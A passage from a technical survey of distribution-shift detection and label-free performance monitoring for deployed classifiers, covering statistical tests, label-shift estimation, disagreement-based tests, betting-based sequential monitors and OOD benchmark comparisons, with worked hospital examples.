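| Predicted labels, chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Softmax outputs, MMD | 16% | 35% | 50% | not run |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |

The chi-squared test compares how often each label occurs, and an autoencoder is a network that compresses images. KS tests on softmax outputs did best overall. One likely reason is that testing ten outputs requires a much milder correction for multiple tests than testing the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. With 100 images per batch, the threshold for the KS statistic is 0.24 for the outputs and would be 0.34 for the pixels. The outputs also preserve the information needed to detect label shift. In *Detecting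 and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) prove that under label shift, the distribution of predicted labels changes whenever the class proportions do, provided the classifier's confusion matrix (its table of predicted against true labels) is invertible. Noise and rotation are not label shifts, but they often change a network's outputs too.

Removing images of one class was among the hardest shifts to detect, because the resulting change is small relative to the KS threshold. With ten classes, removing all images of one changes the distribution of that class's output by about 0.10, removing half of them by about 0.05, and removing a tenth by about 0.01. With 1,000 images per batch and ten tests, the threshold is 0.077, so the test should detect only complete removal. With 10,000 images, the threshold is 0.024, so the test should also detect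 the removal of half. The test should therefore detect one third of these shifts at the smaller batch size and two thirds at the larger, close to the measured rates of 40% and 70%.

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reproduced three of the tests that do not use a classifier and found large differences between datasets that averages hide. With 1,000 images, all three detected every combined shift on MNIST but only about 60% of those on CIFAR-10. In the original study, KS tests on softmax outputs had detected all the combined shifts on both datasets with the same number of images.

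Tests on a classifier's outputs miss input changes that barely affect those outputs. Roschewitz and colleagues found on mammograms that tests on features can be much better than tests on outputs at detecting a new scanner. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) found that detection for Llama Guard, a model that screens text for harmful content, was slowest on text that switches between languages. The paper suggests, but did not test, that the model's scores barely respond to such changes.

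In a test on tabular data, Singh (2026, *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*) shifted only the age column of a census dataset, by up to 20 years. KS tests detected the shift on up to 90% of days and a domain classifier on up to 46%, while MMD with default settings almost never did. Singh lists no rescaling among the preparation steps, so columns with values in the thousands may have dominated the distances MMD uses and hidden the change in age. Singh reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables show the same number with and without it.

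### Estimating new class proportions

Once a test has detected label shift, the hospital can estimate the new class proportions without labels. In the first example of label shift, the network labelled 80% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones as ill, and 10% of patients were ill at first. Suppose it labels 35% of a new batch as ill. Under label shift the 80% and 5% stay the same, so if $q$ is the new share of ill patients,

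$$0.35 = 0.80\,q + 0.05\,(1-q), \qquad q = \frac{0.35 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 0.40$$

Counting the positive predictions would have given 35%. With the 40% estimate, the hospital can calculate the network's new accuracy (89%, as in the earlier example) and correct individual predictions. The odds of illness have risen sixfold, from 1/9 to 2/3, so an image that used to indicate a 30% chance of illness now indicates a 72% chance.

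With $K$ classes there are $K$ such equations. The *confusion matrix* $C$ records how often the classifier predicts each label for each true class, and solving $C q = r$ gives the class proportions $q$ from the observed shares of predicted labels $r$. Lipton and colleagues call this *black box shift estimation* because it needs only the classifier's outputs. The classifier does not have to be accurate or calibrated. They acknowledge that epidemiologists described the same kind of estimator in 1966.

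The method requires a pure label shift, an invertible $C$, and that every class in the new data also occurs in the old data. It becomes unstable when $C$ is close to non-invertible. In the example, dividing by 0.75 turns an error of two percentage points in the 35% into one of 2.7 points. If the network labelled 55% of ill and 45% of healthy patients as ill, the divisor would be 0.10 and the error would be 20 points. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) notes that small errors in $C$ can grow in the same way. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes two alternatives. One adds a penalty that pulls the estimate towards no shift, and the other finds the proportions that best explain the softmax probabilities, assuming those probabilities are correct.

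If the real cause is a new scanner, the method's estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose 10% of patients are still ill, but the scanner raises the share of healthy patients labelled as ill from 5% to 30%. The network again labels 35% of the batch as ill, so the method again estimates 40% illness and 89% accuracy, when the true accuracy is 71%. Lipton and colleagues suggest checking for this by reweighting the old images to the estimated proportions and using MMD to test whether they now match the new ones. This check can detect the scanner's effect if the scanner has changed how the images look.

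### Detectable is not the same as harmful

With 10,000 images in each batch, the 5% threshold of a single KS test drops to about 0.019. The test therefore raises an alarm if the share of images with an MSP below 0.80 rises from 20% to 22%. If the network is right on 70% of these images and 97% of the others, that rise lowers its accuracy by only about half a percentage point. With 100 images per batch, the same test can miss a shift that lowers accuracy by several points.

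Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically significant shift even between MNIST's training and test images, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but the shift did no noticeable harm. With another dataset, they trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one half of a full rotation and tested it on photographs from the other half. The tests easily detected the difference, but accuracy did not suffer. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites an extreme case from supply-chain models, in which every KS test was highly significant and none of the changes mattered in practice.

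A fixed limit on the size of the change avoids alarms over trivial differences. Banks often use the *population stability index*, which divides a measurement's values into bins and sums $(b-a)\log(b/a)$ over them, where $a$ and $b$ are the old and new shares in each bin. A common rule raises an alarm above 0.2 whatever the batch size, so small batches can trigger alarms by chance. With ten bins and no shift, the index averages about 0.18 for a batch of 50 and 0.045 for a batch of 200. Singh found false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 and on 1.6 days with batches of 200.

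A limit on the size of a change does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones of the same size. Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling the images that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new batch, then checking the network's accuracy on them. This method needs few labels, but it can overstate the harm when most of the stream has not changed.

### Tests based on disagreement

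*Detectron*, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) introduced in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, looks for harm without labels. It tests whether another classifier could fit the training data equally well and still give different answers on the new batch. If so, the training data don't determine the right answers there, and the deployed classifier's labels are unreliable. The test works as follows:

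1. Train a second classifier to predict the correct labels on the training data and to disagree with the deployed classifier on the new batch. For each new image, the training loss is the average of $-\log p_c$ over all classes $c$ except the one the deployed classifier chose. A small weight makes disagreement on the whole batch count for less than one training example.
2. Remove the images on which the two classifiers disagree, and train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Repeat this up to five times in total.
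3. Record the share of the batch on which any of these classifiers disagreed.
4. Do the same for 100 batches of the same size from held-out familiar data, and raise an alarm if the new batch's share is above the 95th percentile of theirs.

A variant compares the entropy of the classifiers' averaged predictions instead of how often the classifiers disagree. The table gives detection rates for batches of 10 and 50. CIFAR-10.1 is a later set of images collected to resemble CIFAR-10, and the heart-disease data come from several hospitals.

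| Test | CIFAR-10.1, 10 / 50 | Camelyon17, 10 / 50 | Heart disease, 10 / 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, KS | 7% / 12% | 16% / 87% | 13% / 46% |
| MMD, learned kernel | 24% / 5% | 42% / 69% | 9% / 27% |
| Domain classifier | 3% / 4% | 11% / 59% | 15% / 98% |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33% / 68% | 14% / 82% | 13% / 64% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% | 24% / 82% |
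| Detectron, entropy | 35% / 92% | 97% / 100% | 45% / 100% |

Detectron has a large advantage on very small batches. But accuracy drops under all three shifts, so the comparison does not show that Detectron avoids flagging harmless ones. Whether a shift counts as harmless also depends on the tolerance. *USAD* (2026), which tests for adversarial images, uses CIFAR-10.1 as its example of a benign shift. It proposes testing whether two distributions are close enough instead of exactly equal.

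Detectron needs the training data and further training for every batch. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, which avoids both. D3M gives the network a Bayesian final layer, draws many alternative sets of predictions for the batch from it, and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the network's usual labels. D3M raised few alarms on hospital records from periods when accuracy barely changed.

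With batches of 50 inputs, D3M detected 74% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches, 99% of the Camelyon17 batches and 69% of the heart-disease batches, though the heart-disease figure had a standard deviation of 33 points between runs. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that D3M is competitive with Detectron, but their comparison favours D3M. They allowed D3M a 10% false alarm rate, while their figures for the other methods are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues measured at 5%. They also left out the entropy version of Detectron.

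Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, adapt the idea to models that classify the rows of a table from labelled examples in their input, without retraining. Their method, CALD, briefly trains the last part of the model to disagree on the new batch while staying correct on a small labelled set. An unusually low final loss on the labelled set indicates that disagreeing was easy, so CALD raises an alarm. On 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts and was better at avoiding false alarms on harmless ones. Its main theorem covers only severe shifts, and the required condition held on none of the ten benchmarks where the researchers checked it.

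All these tests can miss wrong labels because they measure only how firmly the old data determine the labels. For example, if a new disease produces the same X-ray shadows as pneumonia, every classifier that fits the old data will agree on the wrong label, "pneumonia".

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other methods estimate accuracy on the new batch directly. The simplest is to average the MSP over the batch, which overstates accuracy if the network is overconfident on the new inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues propose *average thresholded confidence* (ATC) in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). ATC uses labelled data from before the shift to find a threshold such that the share of scores below it equals the error rate. It estimates the error rate on the new batch as the share of new scores below the same threshold.

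In the earlier table of ten predictions, three are wrong, so the threshold lies between the third and fourth lowest scores, 0.70 and 0.77. If 45% of a new batch scores below the threshold, the estimated error rate is 45%. The estimate can be accurate even if the threshold doesn't separate right from wrong predictions. In the table, two of the three predictions below the threshold are right and two of the seven above it are wrong, so the number below it still equals the number of errors. ATC is accurate on new data whenever there are as many right predictions below the threshold as wrong ones above it.

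Garg and colleagues compared ATC with the average confidence and with the rate at which two separately trained networks disagree. The table gives each accuracy estimate's average error in percentage points, after temperature scaling. ATC's score is negative entropy. In the last three rows, each class covers several kinds of object, and "new kinds" means the test images show kinds missing from training.

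| Shift | Average confidence | Two networks | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected or redrawn images | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row. A hospital with a tolerance of three points could use an estimate with an error of 0.8 points but not one with an error of 18, and without labels it cannot tell which to expect.

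### Why no method works for every shift

The same unlabelled inputs are compatible with different accuracies. Suppose the network labels a patient as ill exactly when the image has a shadow, and images differ in no other way. Before the shift, 64% of patients with a shadow were ill and 2.3% of the others were. In the new batch, 35% of images have a shadow. Under covariate shift the first two percentages stay the same, so 24% of patients are ill and the accuracy is 0.35 × 0.64 + 0.65 × 0.977, or 86%. Under label shift, as calculated earlier, 40% are ill and the accuracy is 89%.

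The images are identical in the two cases, so any method gives the same estimate for both and must be wrong in at least one. If the relation between image and illness can change in any way, the accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. Garg and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, the old labelled data and the new inputs determine the new accuracy only if they also determine the new probability of each label given the input. Every successful method therefore depends on an assumption about the shift, stated or not.

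In a direct check on 1.37 million loans, Solozobov altered the outcomes and left the applications unchanged. None of the label-free measures changed, which was certain in advance because none of them uses the outcomes. The same would be true of any test or estimate that uses only inputs and predictions.

A few labels can distinguish covariate shift from label shift, which no number of unlabelled images can do. If radiologists diagnose 100 random patients from the new batch, they should find about 24 ill under covariate shift and about 40 under label shift. In most samples, this difference is too large to attribute to chance.

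## Monitoring a deployed classifier over time

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time a hospital uses it. If nothing changes and the hospital tests an independent batch every day, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%. If the hospital instead tests all the data collected so far, successive tests share data, but the chance of at least one false alarm still grows with repeated testing. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, recomputed a standard lower confidence bound on an average as data arrived. At any one sample size, the bound was above the true average in at most about 10% of runs, as intended. But the share of runs in which it had been above the true average at least once quickly passed 10%.

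The hospital could instead divide the 5% among all future tests, for example by giving the $i$-th test a share proportional to $1/i^2$. The hundredth test then has a level of 0.0003%, so an alarm requires far stronger evidence than at the first test. This is stricter than necessary, because overlapping tests tend to give false alarms together.

### Betting on errors

Tests by betting stay valid no matter how often the hospital checks the results. The hospital starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and, before a radiologist reveals each true label, bets that the network's prediction is wrong. The bet is fair if the error rate is still at its nominal value. If that value is 5%, for example, one fair bet multiplies the wealth by 2.9 after an error and by 0.9 after a correct prediction, since 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1. The wealth cannot grow on average while the error rate is 5% or lower, so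 a large wealth is evidence that the rate has risen.

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, describe such wealth as a *test martingale*, a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative. *Ville's inequality*, from 1939, limits how often its value $W_t$ can ever become large:

$$P\left(W_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} \text{ at some time } t\right) \le \alpha$$

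With $\alpha = 5\%$, the hospital raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20. If many hospitals with unchanged networks each stopped betting at a wealth of 20, their average wealth could not exceed 1. The inequality follows because if more than 5% of them reached 20, those hospitals alone would bring the average above 1.

The inequality applies to a betting scheme fixed in advance, though the scheme can make each bet depend on earlier results. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) points out that the inequality does not by itself justify changing the scheme or the rest of the experiment partway through.

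If the error rate rises to 20%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.2 × ln 2.9 + 0.8 × ln 0.9 = 0.129 per image. An alarm requires the logarithm to reach ln 20 = 3.0, which takes about 23 labelled images at this rate. For example, five errors in 25 images raise the wealth from 1 to 24.9, which is enough for an alarm. If the error rate rises only to 10%, an alarm takes about 257 images.

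Larger bets do not always detect a change faster. Factors of 10.5 for an error and 0.5 for a correct prediction are also fair at an error rate of 5%. At 20%, however, the wealth would tend to shrink, because there are four correct predictions for every error on average, and they divide the wealth by 16 while the error multiplies it by only 10.5. Wealth grows fastest when the factors are the likelihood ratios between the new error rate and the old one, which are 0.20/0.05 = 4 for an error and 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 for a correct prediction. This bet needs about 21 images, but choosing it requires knowing the new error rate.

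The same approach can test other properties. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) outlines a calibration monitor in which each bet is fair if the stated confidence is right. For a prediction with 0.80 confidence, factors of 2 after an error and 0.75 after a correct answer would be fair.

In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) use betting to predict whether an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, will fail. Another model scores each step, and the wealth is the likelihood of the scores so far under failed runs divided by their likelihood under successful runs. Because they have to estimate this ratio, a threshold of $1/\alpha$ no longer guarantees a false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$. They instead set the threshold using the highest value the ratio reached in each of a sample of successful runs.

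### Shifts after a long quiet period

A bettor tends to lose wealth while the classifier is working normally. At an error rate of 5%, the factors of 2.9 and 0.9 average 1, but the logarithm of the wealth falls by an average of 0.047 per image. After 1,000 images, the wealth is typically about $10^{-20}$. If the error rate then rises to 20%, the hospital needs 364 images to bring the wealth back to 1 and another 23 to bring it to 20.

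One fix is to divide the initial wealth into many stakes and start betting with a new one at each image. A stake that starts just after the shift has lost nothing, but it is small. The classical *Shiryaev-Roberts* procedure instead adds a whole new unit of wealth at each image. The table gives the estimated delay for both methods, using the same bet and an error rate that rises to 20%. The divided stakes follow a formula from *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026).

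| Images before the shift | One bet throughout | Divided stake, alarm at 20 | New unit each time, alarm at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 31 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 387 | 110 | 72 |
| 10,000 | 3,665 | 132 | 72 |

The method in the last column has a weaker guarantee. After $t$ images the hospital has put in $t$ units, so without a shift its average total wealth is at most $t$. If the alarm sounds when wealth reaches 10,000, a false alarm therefore takes at least 10,000 images on average, but one will come eventually. With a divided stake, the chance of ever having a false alarm is at most 5%. Liu and colleagues prove that under this stronger guarantee, the delay must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the time before the shift.

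The monitor needs no labels. It ranks a score for each new image, such as the entropy of the classifier's output, within a fixed reference set and bets that the average rank has moved. Because the reference set may be slightly unrepresentative, the monitor deducts a margin from the result of every bet. With 1,000 reference images and 95% confidence, this margin is about 4.3 percentage points of rank. A shift that moves the average rank from 50% to 53% is therefore too small to make any constant bet profitable, however long the shift lasts. The monitor can also miss a shift that makes scores more extreme in both directions without moving the average rank.

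In an ImageNet test where heavy corruption began after 8,000 clean images, the new method had a median detection delay of 51 images, compared with 245 for an earlier method that keeps adjusting a single bet. Within 100 images of the change, the new method had detected 82% of the shifts, while the earlier method had detected none.

In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) add a new unit at each step and also learn what to bet on. A classifier learns to separate recent items from older ones, and the monitor bets that the next item will look recent. The monitor compares the classifier's output on that item with its average output on a calibration set from before the change. The false-alarm guarantee is exact only in the limit of a large calibration set, although 30 items were enough in their experiments.

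They tested this on clinical notes that an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, drafted before and after a known update. The learned bets detected the update faster than measures chosen in advance. But many of the rheumatologists who used the scribe said the update had improved the notes, so the change that triggered the alarm was not harmful.

### Monitoring for harm with labels

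To detect only harmful shifts, a monitor has to track errors. The simple bet requires the hospital to know the old error rate exactly. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead estimate it from labelled data and compute an upper confidence bound. They then compute a *confidence sequence* for the new error rate, a lower bound that holds simultaneously at all times with a stated probability. The alarm sounds when the lower bound on the new rate exceeds the upper bound on the old one by more than the tolerance. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of ever failing, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, whatever kind of shift occurs. The labels may arrive late, but the labelled images must be representative of the stream. If radiologists label only suspicious images, the monitor will overstate the error rate.

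In one experiment, a small network trained on clean handwritten digits received corrupted ones, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Motion blur and added zigzag lines did not consistently trigger alarms, but moving the digit within the image did, although people would arguably consider it the mildest of the three changes.

If the error rate drifts, the guarantee applies to its average since deployment, which can hide a late shift. Suppose the rate is 5% for 10,000 images and then jumps to 20%. With a tolerance of five points, the average takes another 5,000 images to reach 10%, so even a monitor with perfect estimates could not raise an alarm sooner. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every image and raising an alarm as soon as any test rejects. If each test has a false-alarm probability of $\delta$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$.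 *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change detector to harmful shifts and shows that its expected delay depends inversely on how much the average loss has risen.

### Replacing most or all of the labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the classifier's errors. Its estimates are often inaccurate, so they use it only to flag inputs whose predicted error is above a threshold. Suppose that before deployment the second model flagged 6% of all images, made up of 5% that the classifier had mislabelled and 1% that it had labelled correctly. If the second model flags 16% after deployment, and the flagged images with correct labels still make up at most 1% of all images, then at least 15% of the classifier's predictions are wrong.

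This condition is the method's main assumption, and the hospital cannot check it without labels. An ordinary rise in difficult images can violate it. If the flagged share doubles to 12% and one flag in six is still needless, needless flags rise to 2% of images. The calculation then puts errors at 11%, although only 10% of images are both flagged and wrong. Amoukou and colleagues found that violations were small in their experiments.

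They tested the method on four tabular datasets by training models without certain subgroups and then gradually bringing those subgroups back. It detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. But the two methods were scored on different sets of harmful shifts, because they counted a shift as harmful for a method if that method raised an alarm when given the true errors. The first method had 2,971 harmful shifts to find and the second had 1,218, which makes false alarms more likely for the second. On US census data from different states and years, the first method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, with 2% false alarms, and the second detected 1%.

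A few true labels can replace the assumption. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to label most of the stream and a small sample with true labels to correct for that model's mistakes. Suppose the classifier disagrees with the second model on 12% of the unlabelled images. On the labelled images, it disagrees with the second model on 9% and with the true labels on 14%. The second model's labels therefore understate the error rate by 5 points on the labelled images, and adding this correction to the 12% gives an estimated error rate of 17%. The estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, but a better model makes it vary less, which allows a tighter bound and an earlier alarm.

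They tested this on CIFAR-10 images with gradually increasing noise, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. The average error rate exceeded the tolerance at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which used only the labelled images, raised one at about step 800. Using the unlabelled images as well therefore cut the delay by about a fifth. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the test. All the methods had a permitted false-alarm probability of 25%, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

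### Allowing for covariate shift

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) bet on conformal p-values, which rank how badly the model predicts each new labelled example compared with earlier ones. Without a shift, the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, so multiplying the wealth by $1 + \epsilon(p - 0.5)$ is a fair bet for any $\epsilon$ between −1 and 1. A standard monitor of this kind also raises alarms for harmless covariate shifts. WATCH therefore uses an estimated density ratio between new and old inputs to weight the earlier examples. The bets remain fair if the relation between input and label is unchanged and the weights are correct.

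The standard monitor raised an unnecessary alarm on medical spending data with a benign covariate shift, and WATCH did not. On CIFAR-10, WATCH raised no alarm for mild changes in brightness but did raise one when most images had the most severe change.

However, the shifts that WATCH ignores can lower an ordinary classifier's accuracy. The earlier move to a hospital that relies on scanner B is a pure covariate shift that lowers accuracy by eight points, but WATCH with correct weights should not raise an alarm. It is designed for systems that output a set or range of possible answers, which can widen when inputs become harder.

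Prinster and colleagues also compared detection speed on three datasets where the relation between input and label changed. With a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, WATCH needed 116 to 190 examples to detect the change, and the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas needed 537 to 803. Most of this advantage disappeared when both methods used restarts and had the same limit on the average time to a false alarm. WATCH then needed 102 examples to the other method's 111 on medical spending, 156 to 154 on bicycle hire, and 143 to 193 on superconductors.

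The table compares the versions that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The delays come from different data and different false-alarm limits, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Labels after deployment | What an alarm indicates | Condition for the guarantee | Example delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | For every input tested | Higher average error | Labelled inputs represent the stream | 537–803 inputs |
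| Zhang and colleagues | For 1 input in 16 | Higher average error | Labelled inputs represent the stream | 160 steps of 16 inputs |
| Amoukou and colleagues | None | More high errors | Needless flags do not become more common | About 430 inputs |
| Prinster and colleagues | For every input tested | A change that weighting does not correct | Correct weights | 116–190 inputs |
| Liu and colleagues | None | Any change in the average rank of a score | Representative reference set | 51 inputs |

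### Finding the cause

The hospital needs to know what caused an alarm before it can decide what to repair. WATCH narrows down the cause by running a second monitor on the inputs alone. If only this monitor raises an alarm, the likely cause is a covariate shift that the weights can correct. If only the main monitor does, the relation between input and label has probably changed. If both do, Prinster and colleagues diagnose a covariate shift too severe to correct. But label shift can also trigger both, because it usually changes the inputs as well as the chance of each label for a given input.

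Correctly diagnosing a change in a classifier's inputs does not establish whether the world has changed or only the records. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) study a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. Recorded listening can fall because people are listening less, in which case more of them will leave. It can also fall because the software fails to match users to their listening records and fills the gaps with zeros. Retraining may help in the first case, but in the second the software needs to be repaired.

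The cause of the shift also determines how to estimate the model's performance without new labels. *Importance weighting* weights the old, labelled users by the density ratio, as WATCH does. This is correct if the population has changed, but after a matching failure it wrongly treats active users with missing records as inactive. *Optimal transport* pairs new records with old ones and carries over the old labels, which is correct if only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score for simulated versions of each problem.

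| Cause | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching fails | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Leest and colleagues reproduce both kinds of change on old data with known labels. If the logs show that matching failed for half of the users, they set the listening data to zero for a random half of the old users. They then weight the old users to match the new population on features that the failure did not affect, such as age and country. The model's score on this altered data estimates its current performance. They repeat the calculation without the zeros to estimate how much a repair would help.

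On 12 tabular datasets with simulated missing values, the combined method's estimates of the F1 score had an average error of 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting and 4.8 for assuming no change. On loan defaults with missing values, however, assuming no change was more accurate, with an error of 2.9 points compared with 3.4 for the combined method. These tests assumed that the engineers had identified every fault. When four faults occurred together, the estimates became less accurate as more of them went unidentified.

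In a simulated 12-week deployment of the subscriber model, the most visible fault was not always the most important. In week 6, the failure to match user profiles affected many users, but fixing it would have helped little. Correcting a changed table of payment types would have helped most. In week 9, correcting the units of money amounts would have helped most, but without the adjustment for the changed population, the method estimated that this repair would do slight harm. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. The simulated faults had not caused this fall, and the true labels needed to detect it took 37 days to arrive.

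## Results on benchmarks and in working systems

Most published comparisons of detectors use public image collections, where researchers know which inputs are foreign and which labels are wrong. A hospital rarely knows either about the inputs it receives, so a good benchmark result is useful only if it carries over to other data.

### Near and far inputs on OpenOOD

OpenOOD is the most widely used benchmark for OOD detection. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses it to compare about 40 methods, with ResNet-18 networks trained for the smaller datasets and a pretrained ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROC on near-OOD and far-OOD images for some of the methods. ReAct caps unusually large feature values, and ASH sets most feature values to zero and adjusts the rest. Both then compute a score from the resulting logits.

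| Score | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far | ImageNet, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 61.9 / 74.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 / 92.2 | 82.6 / 88.1 | 77.0 / 86.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| ViM | 88.7 / 93.5 | 78.7 / 91.3 | 72.1 / 92.7 |
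| ReAct | 87.1 / 90.4 | 81.9 / 92.3 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |

No method is best on every benchmark. ASH is the best of these scores on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour score is best on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 but five points worse than the MSP on ImageNet. On near-OOD images for ImageNet-200, the MSP beats every other score in the table.

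Zhang and colleagues conclude that near-OOD detection remains harder than far-OOD detection. This is partly true by construction on ImageNet, where they sorted the foreign sets into near and far by how well detectors performed on them. On the CIFAR datasets they sorted by content, and with CIFAR-100 as the training data, the MSP did slightly better on near-OOD images (80.3%) than on far-OOD images (77.8%).

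Rankings also change with the network. When Zhang and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with two vision transformers, ReAct and ASH did much worse, while relative Mahalanobis suited the transformers better. The transformers were about five percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50 but were not clearly better at detection. Rankings can differ even between similar networks. Hassan and colleagues compared ReAct with DICE, which drops the less important weights of the final layer, on four convolutional ImageNet networks. ReAct had the lower FPR95 on ResNet-50 (31% against 36%), but DICE did better on MobileNet-v2 (41% against 49%).

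Recent methods have made more progress on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones. Hassan and colleagues multiply a score by a factor computed from the network's activations before it averages them into features. Combined with ReAct, this lowered ResNet-50's average FPR95 on four common foreign sets to 17%, compared with 65% for the MSP. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, the gain over SCALE was marginal. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train the network with a limit on how much any single weight can contribute to a logit. With the energy score, this raised the near-OOD AUROC from 87.6% to 91.6% on CIFAR-10, but only from 82.50% to 82.52% on ImageNet-200. The plain MSP reaches 83.3% on ImageNet-200 without special training.

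Changing the training data can help more than changing the score. AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 78.2% to 82.2%. Outlier exposure reached 88.3% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, compared with 80.3% for the MSP. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that its auxiliary images resembled one of the near-OOD test sets. On far-OOD images, outlier exposure did worse than several methods that use no outliers.

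These tests treat only images of new classes as foreign. OpenOOD also has a *full-spectrum* test, which adds corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and newly collected photographs of ImageNet's own classes to the familiar images. On this test, the MSP's near-OOD AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other methods lost more than ten points. Zhang and colleagues regard flagging a blurred photograph of a dog as a mistake, since the correct label is still "dog". But the network correctly classified only 54% of the enlarged familiar set, so the test penalises detectors for flagging many misclassified images that a hospital would want flagged.

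### Detecting failures under several kinds of shift

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested whether scores detect wrong predictions rather than foreign images. They trained classifiers on six datasets and tested them on ordinary images, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and new classes. In the new-class tests, they left out familiar images that the classifier mislabelled, so the score only had to separate images of new classes from correctly classified images. The table gives the AURC in thousandths for a vision transformer, and lower is better.

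| Test data | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary images | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, unfamiliar varieties | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| Camelyon17, another hospital | 62.5 | 61.0 | 95.1 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 70.6 | 88.4 | 170 |
| Wildlife photographs, new species | 267 | 271 | 360 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
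| House numbers, new classes from CIFAR-100 | 53.2 | 52.0 | 49.2 |

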